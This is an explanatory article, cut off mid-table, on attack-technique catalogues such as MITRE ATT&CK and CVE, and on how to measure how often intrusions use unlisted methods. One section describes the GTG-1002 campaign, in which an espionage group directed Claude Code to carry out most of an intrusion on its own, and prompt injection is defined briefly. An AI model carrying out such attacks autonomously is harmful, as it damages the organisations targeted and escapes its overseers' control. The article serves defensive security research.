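# How often real intrusions use techniques missing from the threat catalogues of their time

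## What threat catalogues are and how an attack technique gets listed

A threat catalogue is a published list of attack methods, or of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Security teams use these lists to decide what to monitor, compare products, and plan exercises in which colleagues play the attacker. The best-known list of methods is MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes free and revises about twice a year. More than 80% of the North American organisations in a 2022 survey called it "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy, according to MITRE (2026). *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 417 peer-reviewed papers on it. The compilers of both kinds of catalogue usually learn of an attack only after somebody has carried it out, so some real intrusions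 use methods that are not yet listed.

### An intrusion, step by step

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the attacker then does there. The entry is usually a small part of the intrusion. In the invented case below, a criminal group extorts money from a small manufacturer. The labels come from ATT&CK.

| Step | What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
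| 1 | Exploits a flaw in the firm's public web server | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| 2 | Runs commands through a management tool built into Windows | Execution | Windows Management Instrumentation |
| 3 | Sets a timer that restarts the malicious program every night | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job |
| 4 | Sends the program instructions disguised as web traffic | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol |
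| 5 | Copies passwords out of the server's memory | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping |
| 6 | Looks for other machines on the network | Discovery | Remote System Discovery |
| 7 | Copies the program to the file server | Lateral Movement | Lateral Tool Transfer |
| 8 | Encrypts the firm's files and demands payment | Impact | Data Encrypted for Impact |

A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at one stage, and a technique is a general way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific forms with their own entries. A procedure is the exact way one attacker carried out a technique. In step 5, the tactic is Credential Access and the technique is OS Credential Dumping. One of its sub-techniques is LSASS Memory, which means reading passwords from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example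 of a procedure in which an attacker uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into that process and scrape the passwords out. MITRE doesn't give procedures their own entries, but records them as examples on the technique's page.

That one procedure matches three entries (PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory), so the number of labels an analyst assigns can differ from the number of things the attacker did. The tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker may skip some and return to others. Real cases can also be longer than the invented one. Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, break down WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, into eight tactics and 16 techniques.

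### Where ATT&CK came from and what it contains

MITRE developed ATT&CK for a research exercise. In 2010 it set up FMX, a research environment inside a working part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to catch them. Both teams needed a common list of techniques so that the researchers could measure how well the defenders detected the behaviour of earlier attackers. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the first public release, with 96 techniques under nine tactics, to May 2015. Early ATT&CK dealt mainly with Windows networks.

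Much of ATT&CK's content reflects its original purpose, which was to record what attackers do so that others could rehearse against it. MITRE did not try to work out everything an attacker could do. Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, and they refer readers who want one to other MITRE projects.

The catalogue now has three domains: Enterprise, for office networks and cloud services; Mobile, for phones; and ICS, for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. In that version, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), Enterprise has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Mobile has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques, and ICS has 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques.

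The growth of Enterprise from 96 entries to 706 is a poor measure of how inventive attackers have been, because MITRE also changed what the catalogue covers and how it divides techniques. It added Mac and Linux systems in 2017 and cloud services in 2019. In 2020 it introduced sub-techniques because some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow. In April 2026, version 19 also split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so the same act on the same machine can have a different tactic label from one year to the next.

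MITRE keeps old versions of its catalogue, and its *Version History* lists the start and end dates of each one since version 1.0 of January 2018. A researcher who knows the date of an intrusion can therefore look up what the catalogue contained that day.

### From an intrusion to an entry

If the criminal group in step 3 had kept its program running by a method that nobody had described before, several things would have to happen before that method appeared in ATT&CK. If any of them didn't happen, the method would stay unlisted.

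Somebody at the manufacturer has to notice the intrusion. Ransomware is obvious once the files stop opening, but a group that only copies files may leave unnoticed, and then nobody can report the method it used.

Next, investigators have to reconstruct what happened. If the attackers wiped the logs, the firm never kept any, or the owner restores the files from a backup and goes back to work, the investigation may establish steps 1 and 8 and little in between. Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume a technique that a report doesn't mention, unless the incident could not have happened any other way. When a report is too vague to identify a sub-technique, they tell analysts to record only the broader technique, so a new variation is recorded under an existing entry.

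The findings then have to become public, and this stage may well filter out more of them than any other. Strom and colleagues write that "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly", though they give no figure. Victims have to consider their customers and the legal consequences. Under the criteria in the paper's 2020 revision, a behaviour that only non-public sources report in use can qualify if public sources show that the technique exists. ATT&CK does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for threat intelligence.

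After a technique appears in a public report, it still has to be added to the catalogue. MITRE's staff read threat reports but say they "can only get to so much", and they rely heavily on submissions. MITRE's *Contribute* asks each contributor for evidence of use by real adversaries, the closest existing entries, and an explanation of how the submission differs from them. MITRE does not promise to add or even answer every submission, and it gives priority to commonly used behaviour with clear public references. This is sensible for a list meant to help ordinary defenders, but it gives new methods low priority, because each one starts out as something one group has used once.

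Reviewers may add a new technique, a new sub-technique under an existing technique, or a few lines to an existing entry. They ask which tactic the behaviour serves, how closely it resembles existing entries, and whether defenders would have to detect or prevent it differently. Strom and colleagues work through two cases. Process injection, in which an attacker hides code inside a legitimate program that is already running, got its own entry because many groups used it and its core behaviour differed enough from related methods. The paper treats SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands through a badly secured web page, as a variation of Exploit Public-Facing Application and recommends adding it to that entry as a technical detail, so one of the most familiar attacks on the web has no entry of its own. The imaginary method from step 3 could likewise become a detail in the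 Scheduled Task/Job entry.

The last step is the release of new content, which happens roughly every six months, so a technique approved just after one release has to wait for the next. Version 19 came out on 28 April 2026 and version 20 about five and a half months later. The listing lag is the whole delay from a technique's first known use to its entry in the catalogue.

Outsiders cannot directly count the techniques that never reach publication, because these leave no public trace. Once a report is published, a researcher can check whether the version of ATT&CK from that time listed the technique. Any such measurement therefore covers only techniques that somebody detected, understood and wrote about.

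A few older entries may have been listed before the first known attack that used them. The 2020 criteria allowed techniques from published research by red teams (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), even without known criminal use, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt such work. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still describe this practice, but the contribution rules now exclude behaviour that has appeared only in laboratories or red-team exercises.

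### Lists of flaws

The other kind of catalogue lists defects in software. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. MITRE runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that a network of authorised bodies assigns the identifiers. These bodies include software vendors, open-source projects and research groups, and each covers an agreed range of products. A published record needs an identifier, a description and at least one public reference, but the vulnerability need not have been used in an attack.

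CISA therefore keeps a second, much narrower list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* dates to 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, and so do attacks on honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract intruders. Scanning for the flaw does not count, nor does a researcher's demonstration. The list has legal force inside the US government, where a June directive from CISA (2026) requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones.

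VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a broader list of the same type. By VulnCheck's count, it added 717 exploited vulnerabilities in 2024, while CISA added 170. The gap is too wide to attribute to VulnCheck's interest in selling its product, and other lists vary just as much. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* page, which compares several of them, shows 62 entries for a list from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and 1,307 for one that the Shadowserver Foundation draws from its worldwide network of honeypots. A list's contents depend on who is monitoring, what tools they use, and how much proof they require.

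*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an attempt to write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law after a contracting failure in 2025. CISA has also published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records while their number surges. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement.

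Whether an intrusion used something "unlisted" depends on which list is meant. A CVE record describes a defect in particular software, which the vendor's patch normally removes, while an ATT&CK entry describes something attackers do and stays relevant whichever defect they use. In step 1 of the invented case, the flaw in the web server might have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. It might not have been on any list of exploited flaws, but ATT&CK would still have had a suitable label for the step. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password exploits no software flaw, so CVE has no record for it, but ATT&CK lists the behaviour under Valid Accounts.

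### Why incompleteness needs a rate

The people who maintain these catalogues do not consider them complete. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that defenders often cannot know every procedure in advance. MITRE's present rules make some gaps almost inevitable, because if a technique can be added only after real attackers have used it, every added technique was missing when it was first used. This would be true whether attackers invented one technique in ten years or ten in a day, but defenders would want to prepare very differently for those two rates.

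Defenders need to know how often attackers use unlisted techniques, which can be measured in at least two ways. The step rate is the share of all attacker steps, across intrusions, that had no catalogue entry at the time. The intrusion rate is the share of intrusions that contained at least one such step. Suppose 100 intrusions of eight steps each include eight unlisted steps in total. The step rate is 8/800, or 1%. The intrusion rate is also 1% if all eight unlisted steps belong to one intrusion, but 8% if they fall in eight different intrusions. The level of detail matters at least as much, since a step's tactic and technique can be listed while its sub-technique is missing.

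The question is how often real intrusions have used a method that had no entry of its own, at each level of detail, in the catalogue version current on that date. The answer matters for testing AI systems as well as for network defence. People who test these systems also work from lists of known threats, both when they try to make a system cause harm and when they measure whether a model could help someone do serious damage. The reliability of a claim that such a test covered the threats therefore depends on how often lists of this kind leave out what attackers go on to do.

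## Deciding what counts as a missing technique

An analyst can match almost any attack to a catalogue entry by describing it broadly enough, but almost none when describing it in full. A miss rate therefore means little unless the analyst first fixes the level of detail.

### One attack at four levels

In September 2025 a group of spies attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government bodies. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the group misused, calls it GTG-1002, and MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes it as probably linked to China. The group worked mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To enter one network, it had the agent write and launch an attack on a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a web server send requests for them. The description of that step depends on the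 level of detail used.

| Level | The step at that level | Did ATT&CK list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Initial Access | Yes |
| Technique | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Yes |
| Sub-technique | Server-side request forgery against a public web server | No, this technique has no sub-techniques |
| Procedure or specific vulnerability | A payload written for this flaw in this server | No |

The miss rate for tactics is close to zero whatever attackers do, because tactics are broad goals such as getting in, staying in and collecting data. Pennington (2020), in *Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports*, a MITRE training course, reminds analysts that they have only 14 tactics to choose from. The miss rate for procedures is close to 100%, because nobody can list a payload before its author has written it. Neither figure would help a defender much. Specific vulnerabilities are an exception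 at the procedure level, since a flaw may have had a public CVE record for years before anyone exploits it. A researcher can count the share of exploited flaws that lacked a record, and that share could be high or low.

The way MITRE divides techniques from sub-techniques complicates the measurement. In July 2020 MITRE cut the number of Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156 and created 272 sub-techniques. A fairly narrow method that could have counted as a missing technique before the change would more likely count as a missing sub-technique afterwards.

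The divisions are also uneven. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) counted 358 techniques across all three domains of a 2024 version of ATT&CK, and 237 had no sub-techniques. Exploit Public-Facing Application still has none in version 20, as Rees shows in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. When a step falls under such a technique, the analyst has to check whether the technique's own entry describes the specific method used. The entry for Exploit Public-Facing Application doesn't single out GTG-1002's forgery flaw, because it covers many kinds of flaws.

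### A study in which every action fitted

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared ATT&CK with the behaviour of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques. The most common technique was Develop Capabilities, which 574 accounts used, nearly all of them for malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network.

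All 13,873 observations fitted an entry. If Anthropic had drawn them independently and at random, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about one in 4,600, with 95% confidence. But Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK. Selecting for detail is hard to separate from selecting for fit, because analysts will struggle to record an action as a technique if it resembles no entry. The perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the catalogue is complete.

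Some entries are also so broad that almost anything would fit. Malware Development, which covers 560 of the 832 accounts, would include a new kind of malware as easily as an old one. An action from the spring of 2025 could also match an entry that did not exist at the time, because MITRE released version 18 in October 2025, more than halfway through the study period.

The 13,873 observations also may not correspond to individual attacker steps. They average 16.7 per account, almost the same as the median number of distinct techniques, which suggests that the researchers counted each technique about once per account. Many of the account holders were asking Claude for help with preparations, so the accounts are not a sample of intrusions.

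### New combinations of listed steps

Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous actors differed from the rest in using an AI agent that chained the steps of an attack together by itself. ATT&CK version 18 had no entry for this. They name three behaviours without an identifier: running a whole attack autonomously, deciding in real time where to move next, and carrying out steps under an AI's direction with no human involved.

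GTG-1002 is their main example. They gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, and GTG-1002 scored 100 with only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had similar counts, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was just 0.27.

They argue that the difference lay in how the group had set up its tools. The group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, and connected it to open-source attack tools. Once inside a network, Claude found databases and administrators' portals, collected keys and access tokens, and used them to reach further systems. It chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator. Humans set the objectives and directed the final download of data. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation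 independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

However, the risk score can't confirm this explanation. The score gives up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and related signals, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for impact. Agentic coding tools and programmatic access earn the most points in the second of these categories. A skilled espionage group that used an agentic coding tool to break into government systems would have scored highly even if a human had picked every step. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

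MITRE has mapped the same campaign, drawing on Anthropic's original report of November 2025, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a machine-readable copy of the mapping, uses version 19 and contains 26 entries, none for orchestration. The mapping mentions autonomy only in the wording of its examples. Under Automated Collection, for instance, MITRE notes that Claude Code gathered large volumes of data without human direction.

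One way to see orchestration is as a new combination of listed steps, and on that view it can't sensibly count as a missing technique. The 706 Enterprise entries in version 20 allow about 350 million different sequences of three steps, and real intrusions are usually longer than that. Nearly every intrusion would be new, and the miss rate would be close to 100% however good the catalogue was. MITRE records sequences with a separate tool, Attack Flow, which CTID's *Blog Posts* present as a way to turn incident evidence into connected flows. (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.)

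An entry for orchestration is easier to justify if one sees it as a method of running an operation. Orchestration also seems to recur. Google Cloud describes malware called PROMPTSPY, in which an AI model interprets the state of the victim's system and generates commands based on it. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones, and they say Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

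However, ATT&CK has no entry for a human operator deciding which machine to attack next. A defender sees the resulting commands and may be able to tell a model's decision from a person's only by its speed. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that, in research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods that defenders already face.

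A cleaner solution is to judge each step separately and record any new combination of steps without counting it in either the step rate or the intrusion rate. The drawback is that an intrusion like GTG-1002's can then have very few unlisted steps even though the attackers ran it in a new way.

### Mandiant's longer list

Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, has its own list of techniques, which is much longer than ATT&CK's. Mandiant (2023) announced that it had mapped another 150 of them to ATT&CK, for a total of more than 2,300 "Mandiant techniques and subsequent findings". ATT&CK's Enterprise domain had roughly 600 entries at the time, and Saha and colleagues counted 637 in the version from a year later.

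Mandiant had matched every item in its total to ATT&CK, so each already had some place in the catalogue. The difference of 1,700 between the two totals is therefore not a count of techniques that ATT&CK lacked. It arises mainly because Mandiant divides the same behaviour more finely, into nearly four items for every ATT&CK entry.

Even if each of the 600 entries had an exact match on Mandiant's list, about 1,700 of the 2,300 items, or 74%, would have no entry of their own. The list therefore gives a miss rate of zero if a broader entry is good enough, and about 74% if it isn't. These rates are shares of a list, whereas a step rate would also depend on how often attackers use each item. The phrase "subsequent findings" also leaves some doubt about whether all 2,300 items are techniques.

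Mandiant's figure would leave out any technique that Mandiant could not match to anything in ATT&CK, so ATT&CK could still have had real gaps in 2023.

### Unknown, unlisted and ignored

When people say that an attack was "novel" or that a defender's list "didn't cover it", they may mean any of three things.

Sometimes only the attacker knew the method. The usual example is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered. The defender could not have read about the method beforehand, and has to rely on measures that work without recognising the attack, such as limiting which machines can connect to each other.

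In other cases the method is public knowledge but has no entry. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone feeds an AI system instructions that change its behaviour, either directly or through a web page or file that the system reads. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes both forms in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. MITRE also had an entry for it in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Rees's matrix shows that ATT&CK gained entries for direct and indirect prompt injection only with version 20, in October 2026. Until then, a security team that read only ATT&CK would have found no entry under that name, although other sources had covered the attack for some time. Classification is less clear when a company such as Mandiant knows a method from its own investigations but has not published it.

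The defender may also have done nothing about a method that the catalogue already listed. In the invented ransomware case, the manufacturer may have left its web server unpatched for months after the vendor published a fix. That failure of defence does not show whether the catalogue was complete.

A technique counts as missing if the catalogue had no entry for it at the time of the intrusion, whether it was unknown or already public. The catalogue's history looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to search conference talks, blogs and other catalogues for earlier descriptions to tell them apart. A listed technique that the defender ignored does not count.

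### Three verdicts

Someone who checks an intrusion report against a catalogue, a coder for short, can give each step one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own entry | An entry describes this method in particular | GTG-1002 made a local account as a back door (Create Account: Local Account) |
| Broader entry only | An entry covers the method as one case among many | GTG-1002 exploited a request forgery flaw (Exploit Public-Facing Application) |
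| No entry | A tactic fits, but no technique does | An attacker hid instructions in a web page for an AI agent to read, before version 20 (Execution) |

The prompt injection example is the weakest of these, because a coder could probably stretch the older technique Exploitation for Client Execution to cover it.

The coder checks each step against the version of the catalogue that was current on the day the step took place. For example, in one of its 26 entries for GTG-1002, MITRE files the documentation that Claude wrote during the attack under Generate Content. The security vendor SCYTHE describes that technique as an addition in version 19, which came out seven months after the campaign. A coder who used the latest version would record that the step had its own entry, although it had none at the time.

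Next, the coder writes down what the attacker did before looking for a match in the catalogue. Pennington warns that analysts who jump straight to the techniques favour those they already know, which would make the catalogue look more complete than it is. If several entries fit the same step, only the best verdict counts. If the report is too vague to support any verdict, the coder leaves the step out. MITRE records the broader technique in such cases, but doing so here would make poor reporting look like a gap in the catalogue.

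The original report is also a safer source than MITRE's page about the attacker. Saha and colleagues extracted technique identifiers from the reports that ATT&CK cites, and found more than MITRE had recorded from them. They also found that 388 of the 839 techniques and sub-techniques, or 46%, had no link to any attacker group. MITRE's list of 26 techniques for GTG-1002 similarly lacks Remote Services: SSH, Exploitation of Remote Services and Archive Collected Data, which Guru and colleagues include in their mapping of the group.

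Some steps remain hard to classify. For example, before version 19, an attacker might have asked a public chatbot to research a company's staff. MITRE now lists this as *Query Public AI Services*, separate from the older *Search Open Websites/Domains*, because an AI service can gather and analyse public information at scale. One coder might file the earlier cases under the older technique and record a broader entry, while another might decide that asking a model is different from searching a website and record no entry.

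For this reason, two people should code each report separately, compare their verdicts and publish how often they disagreed. Pennington's course recommends such comparisons for ordinary mapping and gives an example where two analysts agree on three entries for the same report and differ on the others. The course treats such differences as acceptable ("It's okay to disagree!"), but if unlisted steps are rare, a few disputed verdicts could double or halve the rate.

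### Strict and lenient readings

On a strict reading, a step is missing, or "unlisted", if it has no entry of its own. On a lenient reading, it is missing only if no entry covers it, even broadly. Suppose a coder examines 200 steps and finds that 170 have their own entry, 26 are covered only by a broader entry and four are not covered by any. The strict step rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the lenient one is 4/200, or 2%.

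The case for the strict reading is that defenders have to recognise particular methods. A firm can learn from the ATT&CK entry Exploit Public-Facing Application that somebody may attack its web server. The entry is less help in spotting the sign of a request forgery attack, which is a server making odd requests to internal systems. MITRE weighs such differences in detection when it reviews submissions, so a later decision to create a separate entry is some evidence that the broader one was not enough. CTID's researchers make a related point when they propose measuring the depth and quality of detection, and not only which ATT&CK techniques a product can detect.

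But the strict reading also counts methods that every defender knows, such as SQL injection, as missing. The result also depends heavily on how much detail the coder uses to describe a step, as Mandiant's list shows. A broad entry may be enough where one measure works against a whole class of attacks. For example, a firm that restricts which systems its web server can contact has some protection against many different flaws, whether or not ATT&CK describes them separately.

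The lenient rate therefore better measures how often attackers do something that fits nowhere in the catalogue, while the strict rate better measures how often a defender would need more detail than the catalogue provides. Readers can calculate both rates if a researcher publishes the number of steps under each verdict.

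## Measuring lateness from the catalogue's revision history

Checking intrusion reports step by step is slow, and two careful coders can still disagree. MITRE's revisions offer a quicker measure. If MITRE adds an entry for something attackers were already doing, the dates show how long the catalogue lacked that entry. This measure can show how many methods MITRE later decided to list separately, and how late those entries came. It can't produce a step rate or an intrusion rate, because it counts catalogue entries rather than attackers' actions.

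### The procedure

1. Compare two consecutive versions of the catalogue. Since version 13, MITRE has published a detailed changelog with each release, in one form for people and another for software. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) maintains tools that show the same changes.
2. List every entry that appears only in the newer version, and every entry that MITRE has withdrawn. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* distinguishes two kinds of withdrawal. MITRE "revokes" an entry when another one replaces it, and "deprecates" an entry when it retires it without a replacement.
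3. Cross out the additions that only reorganise older content, such as a renamed entry, a piece split off from a broader one, or a new heading over existing entries. Mark separately those that appeared because MITRE widened the catalogue's scope.
4. Find the first known use of each method that remains. In practice this is usually the earliest dated report of a real attack that MITRE cites in the entry.
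5. Subtract that date from the release date of the version in which the entry first appeared. The result is the listing lag.

MITRE added the entry Query Public AI Services in version 19, released on 28 April 2026. It covers attackers who use a public chatbot to research their targets. The earliest report MITRE cites there is one Microsoft published on 14 February 2024, about state-backed and criminal groups using language models, so the lag is 26 months. MITRE released four other versions in between.

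The sorting and the lags below are original calculations from release notes and changelogs, not figures that MITRE has published.

### What the version counts show

MITRE's release notes usually state how many techniques and sub-techniques the Enterprise domain contains. The table skips versions 3, 4, 5 and 8.

| Version | Released | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Net change from the row above |
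|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2018 | 188 | none | 188 | |
| 2 | April 2018 | 219 | none | 219 | +31 |
| 6 | October 2019 | 266 | none | 266 | +47 |
| 7 | July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 | +162 |
| 9 | April 2021 | 185 | 367 | 552 | +124 |
| 10 | October 2021 | 188 | 379 | 567 | +15 |
| 11 | April 2022 | 191 | 386 | 577 | +10 |
| 12 | October 2022 | 193 | 401 | 594 | +17 |
| 13 | April 2023 | 196 | 411 | 607 | +13 |
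| 14 | October 2023 | 201 | 424 | 625 | +18 |
| 15 | April 2024 | 202 | 435 | 637 | +12 |
| 16 | October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 | +19 |
| 17 | April 2025 | 211 | 468 | 679 | +23 |
| 18 | October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 | +12 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 | +6 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 | +9 |

The largest jumps came from edits to the catalogue. Version 7 introduced sub-techniques. Between versions 7 and 9, MITRE closed PRE-ATT&CK, a separate list of what attackers do before they break in, and moved its content into Enterprise as two new tactics. Version 9 also added coverage of containers, the sealed packages in which many firms now run their software, and MITRE (2021) counts this among that version's biggest changes.

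Growth has been steadier since then. From version 14 to version 20, Enterprise gained 26 techniques and 55 sub-techniques, and the number of each grew by 13%. That is a net gain of 81 entries in just under three years, or about 27 a year, but this figure is a poor guide to how many new methods attackers come up with each year.

One problem is that withdrawals cancel out additions in the net change in entries. The notes for versions 15, 16 and 20 list no withdrawn Enterprise techniques, and Tidal Cyber (2025), a security company that loads each release into its own product, found none in version 18 either. In version 17, MITRE revoked one entry, DLL Side-Loading, and merged it into a neighbouring entry because the two overlapped and users often confused them. In version 19, it revoked 17. Adding these withdrawals back to the net change gives the number of entries MITRE added.

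| Version | Added | Withdrawn | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 16 | 19 | 0 | +19 |
| 17 | 24 | 1 | +23 |
| 18 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 19 | 23 | 17 | +6 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| All six | 99 | 18 | +81 |

Version 19 had the smallest net growth of the six but the second-largest number of additions. Neither number measures how much of the content was new, and the 99 additions are no better a measure than the 81.

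Some additions also reflect a decision to cover a new platform. Version 17 extended Enterprise to ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual computers on one physical machine, which attackers had been breaking into for years. A single change in behaviour can also add several entries if MITRE creates a technique and two sub-techniques for it at once. Conversely, even an important new method adds nothing to the count if reviewers write it into an existing entry.

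The catalogue's lists of groups, software and campaigns grew faster than its list of methods. Between versions 14 and 20, according to MITRE, the number of Enterprise groups rose from 141 to 178 (about 26%), pieces of software from 648 to 842 (about 30%), and campaigns from 23 to 57. The number of methods rose by about 13%. This would make sense if most newly documented attackers use methods that others used before them. But it is only weak evidence of that, because analysts try to fit each new report to the existing entries before they propose a new one.

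### Version 18 to version 19, entry by entry

To find out what an increase consists of, one has to read the added entries. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* for versions 18 and 19 gives the full description and references of each, and lists the 17 revoked entries with their replacements. The totals agree with the release notes: 691 entries plus 23 additions minus 17 revocations makes 697.

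| Verdict | Number | Added entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation: replaces a revoked entry | 15 | Disable or Modify Tools; Disable or Modify Windows Event Log; Disable or Modify Cloud Log; Modify or Spoof Tool UI; Disable or Modify Linux Audit System Log; Clear Windows Event Logs; Clear Linux or Mac System Logs; Disable or Modify System Firewall; Cloud Firewall; Network Device Firewall; Safe Mode Boot; Downgrade Attack; Prevent Command History Logging; Impersonation; Email Spoofing |
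| Reorganisation: new heading or split | 3 | Social Engineering; Windows Host Firewall; Exploitation for Defense Impairment |
| Widened scope | 3 | Generate Content, with separate entries for written and for audio-visual content |
| Candidate for new behaviour | 2 | Hiding code in invisible Unicode characters; Query Public AI Services |

Most of the reorganisation follows from MITRE splitting the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging their tools. MITRE revoked the old technique Impair Defenses, which had covered much of the damage to tools, and spread its sub-techniques over several new entries. The descriptions barely changed. For example, the text on restarting Windows in safe mode, where many security programs don't run, is the same in the revoked entry and its replacement. The 17 revoked entries have only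 15 replacements because MITRE merged three of them into Disable or Modify Tools.

Three more additions have no revoked predecessor but still describe old behaviour. Social Engineering is a new parent for Impersonation and Email Spoofing, and its description also covers phishing, which ATT&CK had listed for years. Windows Host Firewall covers part of the older firewall entry, which already mentioned changing settings through the Windows Registry and Control Panel.

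Classifying Exploitation for Defense Impairment as a reorganisation is less certain. It covers attacks on flaws in security software, and the catalogue already had an entry called Exploitation for Defense Evasion. The only report MITRE cites for the new entry dates from August 2023, and MITRE retrieved it the following month, so the material had probably been in the catalogue for some time. A coder who disagreed would move this one entry from reorganisation to new behaviour.

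The Generate Content family is harder to classify. MITRE describes written content as including phishing lures, false job adverts and fake business correspondence, and says that people may write them by hand. Criminals did all of this long before 2026, so the addition mainly extends the catalogue to the preparation of such material. The audio-visual entry is more plausibly new, since it includes altering a voice or face during a live call. But one of its references is a 2022 Europol report on deepfakes, and forged photographs and identity documents are far older.

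That leaves two clear candidates. The first is hiding malicious code in Unicode characters that take up space in a file but don't show on screen, so a programmer reviewing the file sees a blank. MITRE cites reports of this in a phishing kit in April 2025, in malware that spread through calendar invitations in May, and in a worm in October. The second is Query Public AI Services.

By this count, two of the 23 additions (9%) describe newly seen behaviour, or five (22%) if the whole Generate Content family counts as new. Using the net change of six as the number of new methods would give three times the first figure and come close to the second only by coincidence.

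The strict and lenient readings also give different results here. Neither of the two candidates had its own entry in version 18, so both were missing on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, Obfuscated Files or Information already covered hiding code in almost any form, and Search Open Websites/Domains arguably covered the research that attackers now do with a chatbot. On that reading, version 19 may not have added any method that the catalogue didn't already cover.

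Outside Enterprise, the same release shows how sub-techniques distort a count. ATT&CK for industrial control systems had 83 techniques and no sub-techniques in version 18. In version 19 it had 79 techniques and 18 sub-techniques, so the number of techniques fell by four while the total rose by 14. MITRE revoked nine techniques and turned them into sub-techniques. Default Credentials, for example, became a form of Insecure Credentials.

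None of version 20's nine Enterprise additions replaced an existing entry, and MITRE describes the release as mainly an expansion to cover recent attacks, with techniques that target or use AI systems. Two of the additions shown in Rees's matrix, direct and indirect prompt injection, may describe new behaviour. If they and most of the other seven do, version 20 listed more new methods than version 19, with fewer than half as many additions.

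### How late the entries came

Two entries from one release are too few to estimate the lag, so the table below adds eight from earlier versions. All ten describe methods that had no entry of their own before, and MITRE cites a dated report of real attackers for each. The reports on container roles and cloud accounts give only a year, so the lags for those entries can only be narrowed to a range.

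| Method | First listed | Earliest attack report cited | Lag in full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to an older, weaker version of a system feature | Version 10, October 2021 | May 2021 | 5 |
| Restarting Windows in safe mode to disable defences | Version 10, October 2021 | December 2019 | 22 |
| Showing a fake "healthy" status for a disabled security tool | Version 13, April 2023 | November 2022 | 5 |
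| Disabling the Linux audit log | Version 14, October 2023 | February 2014 | 116 |
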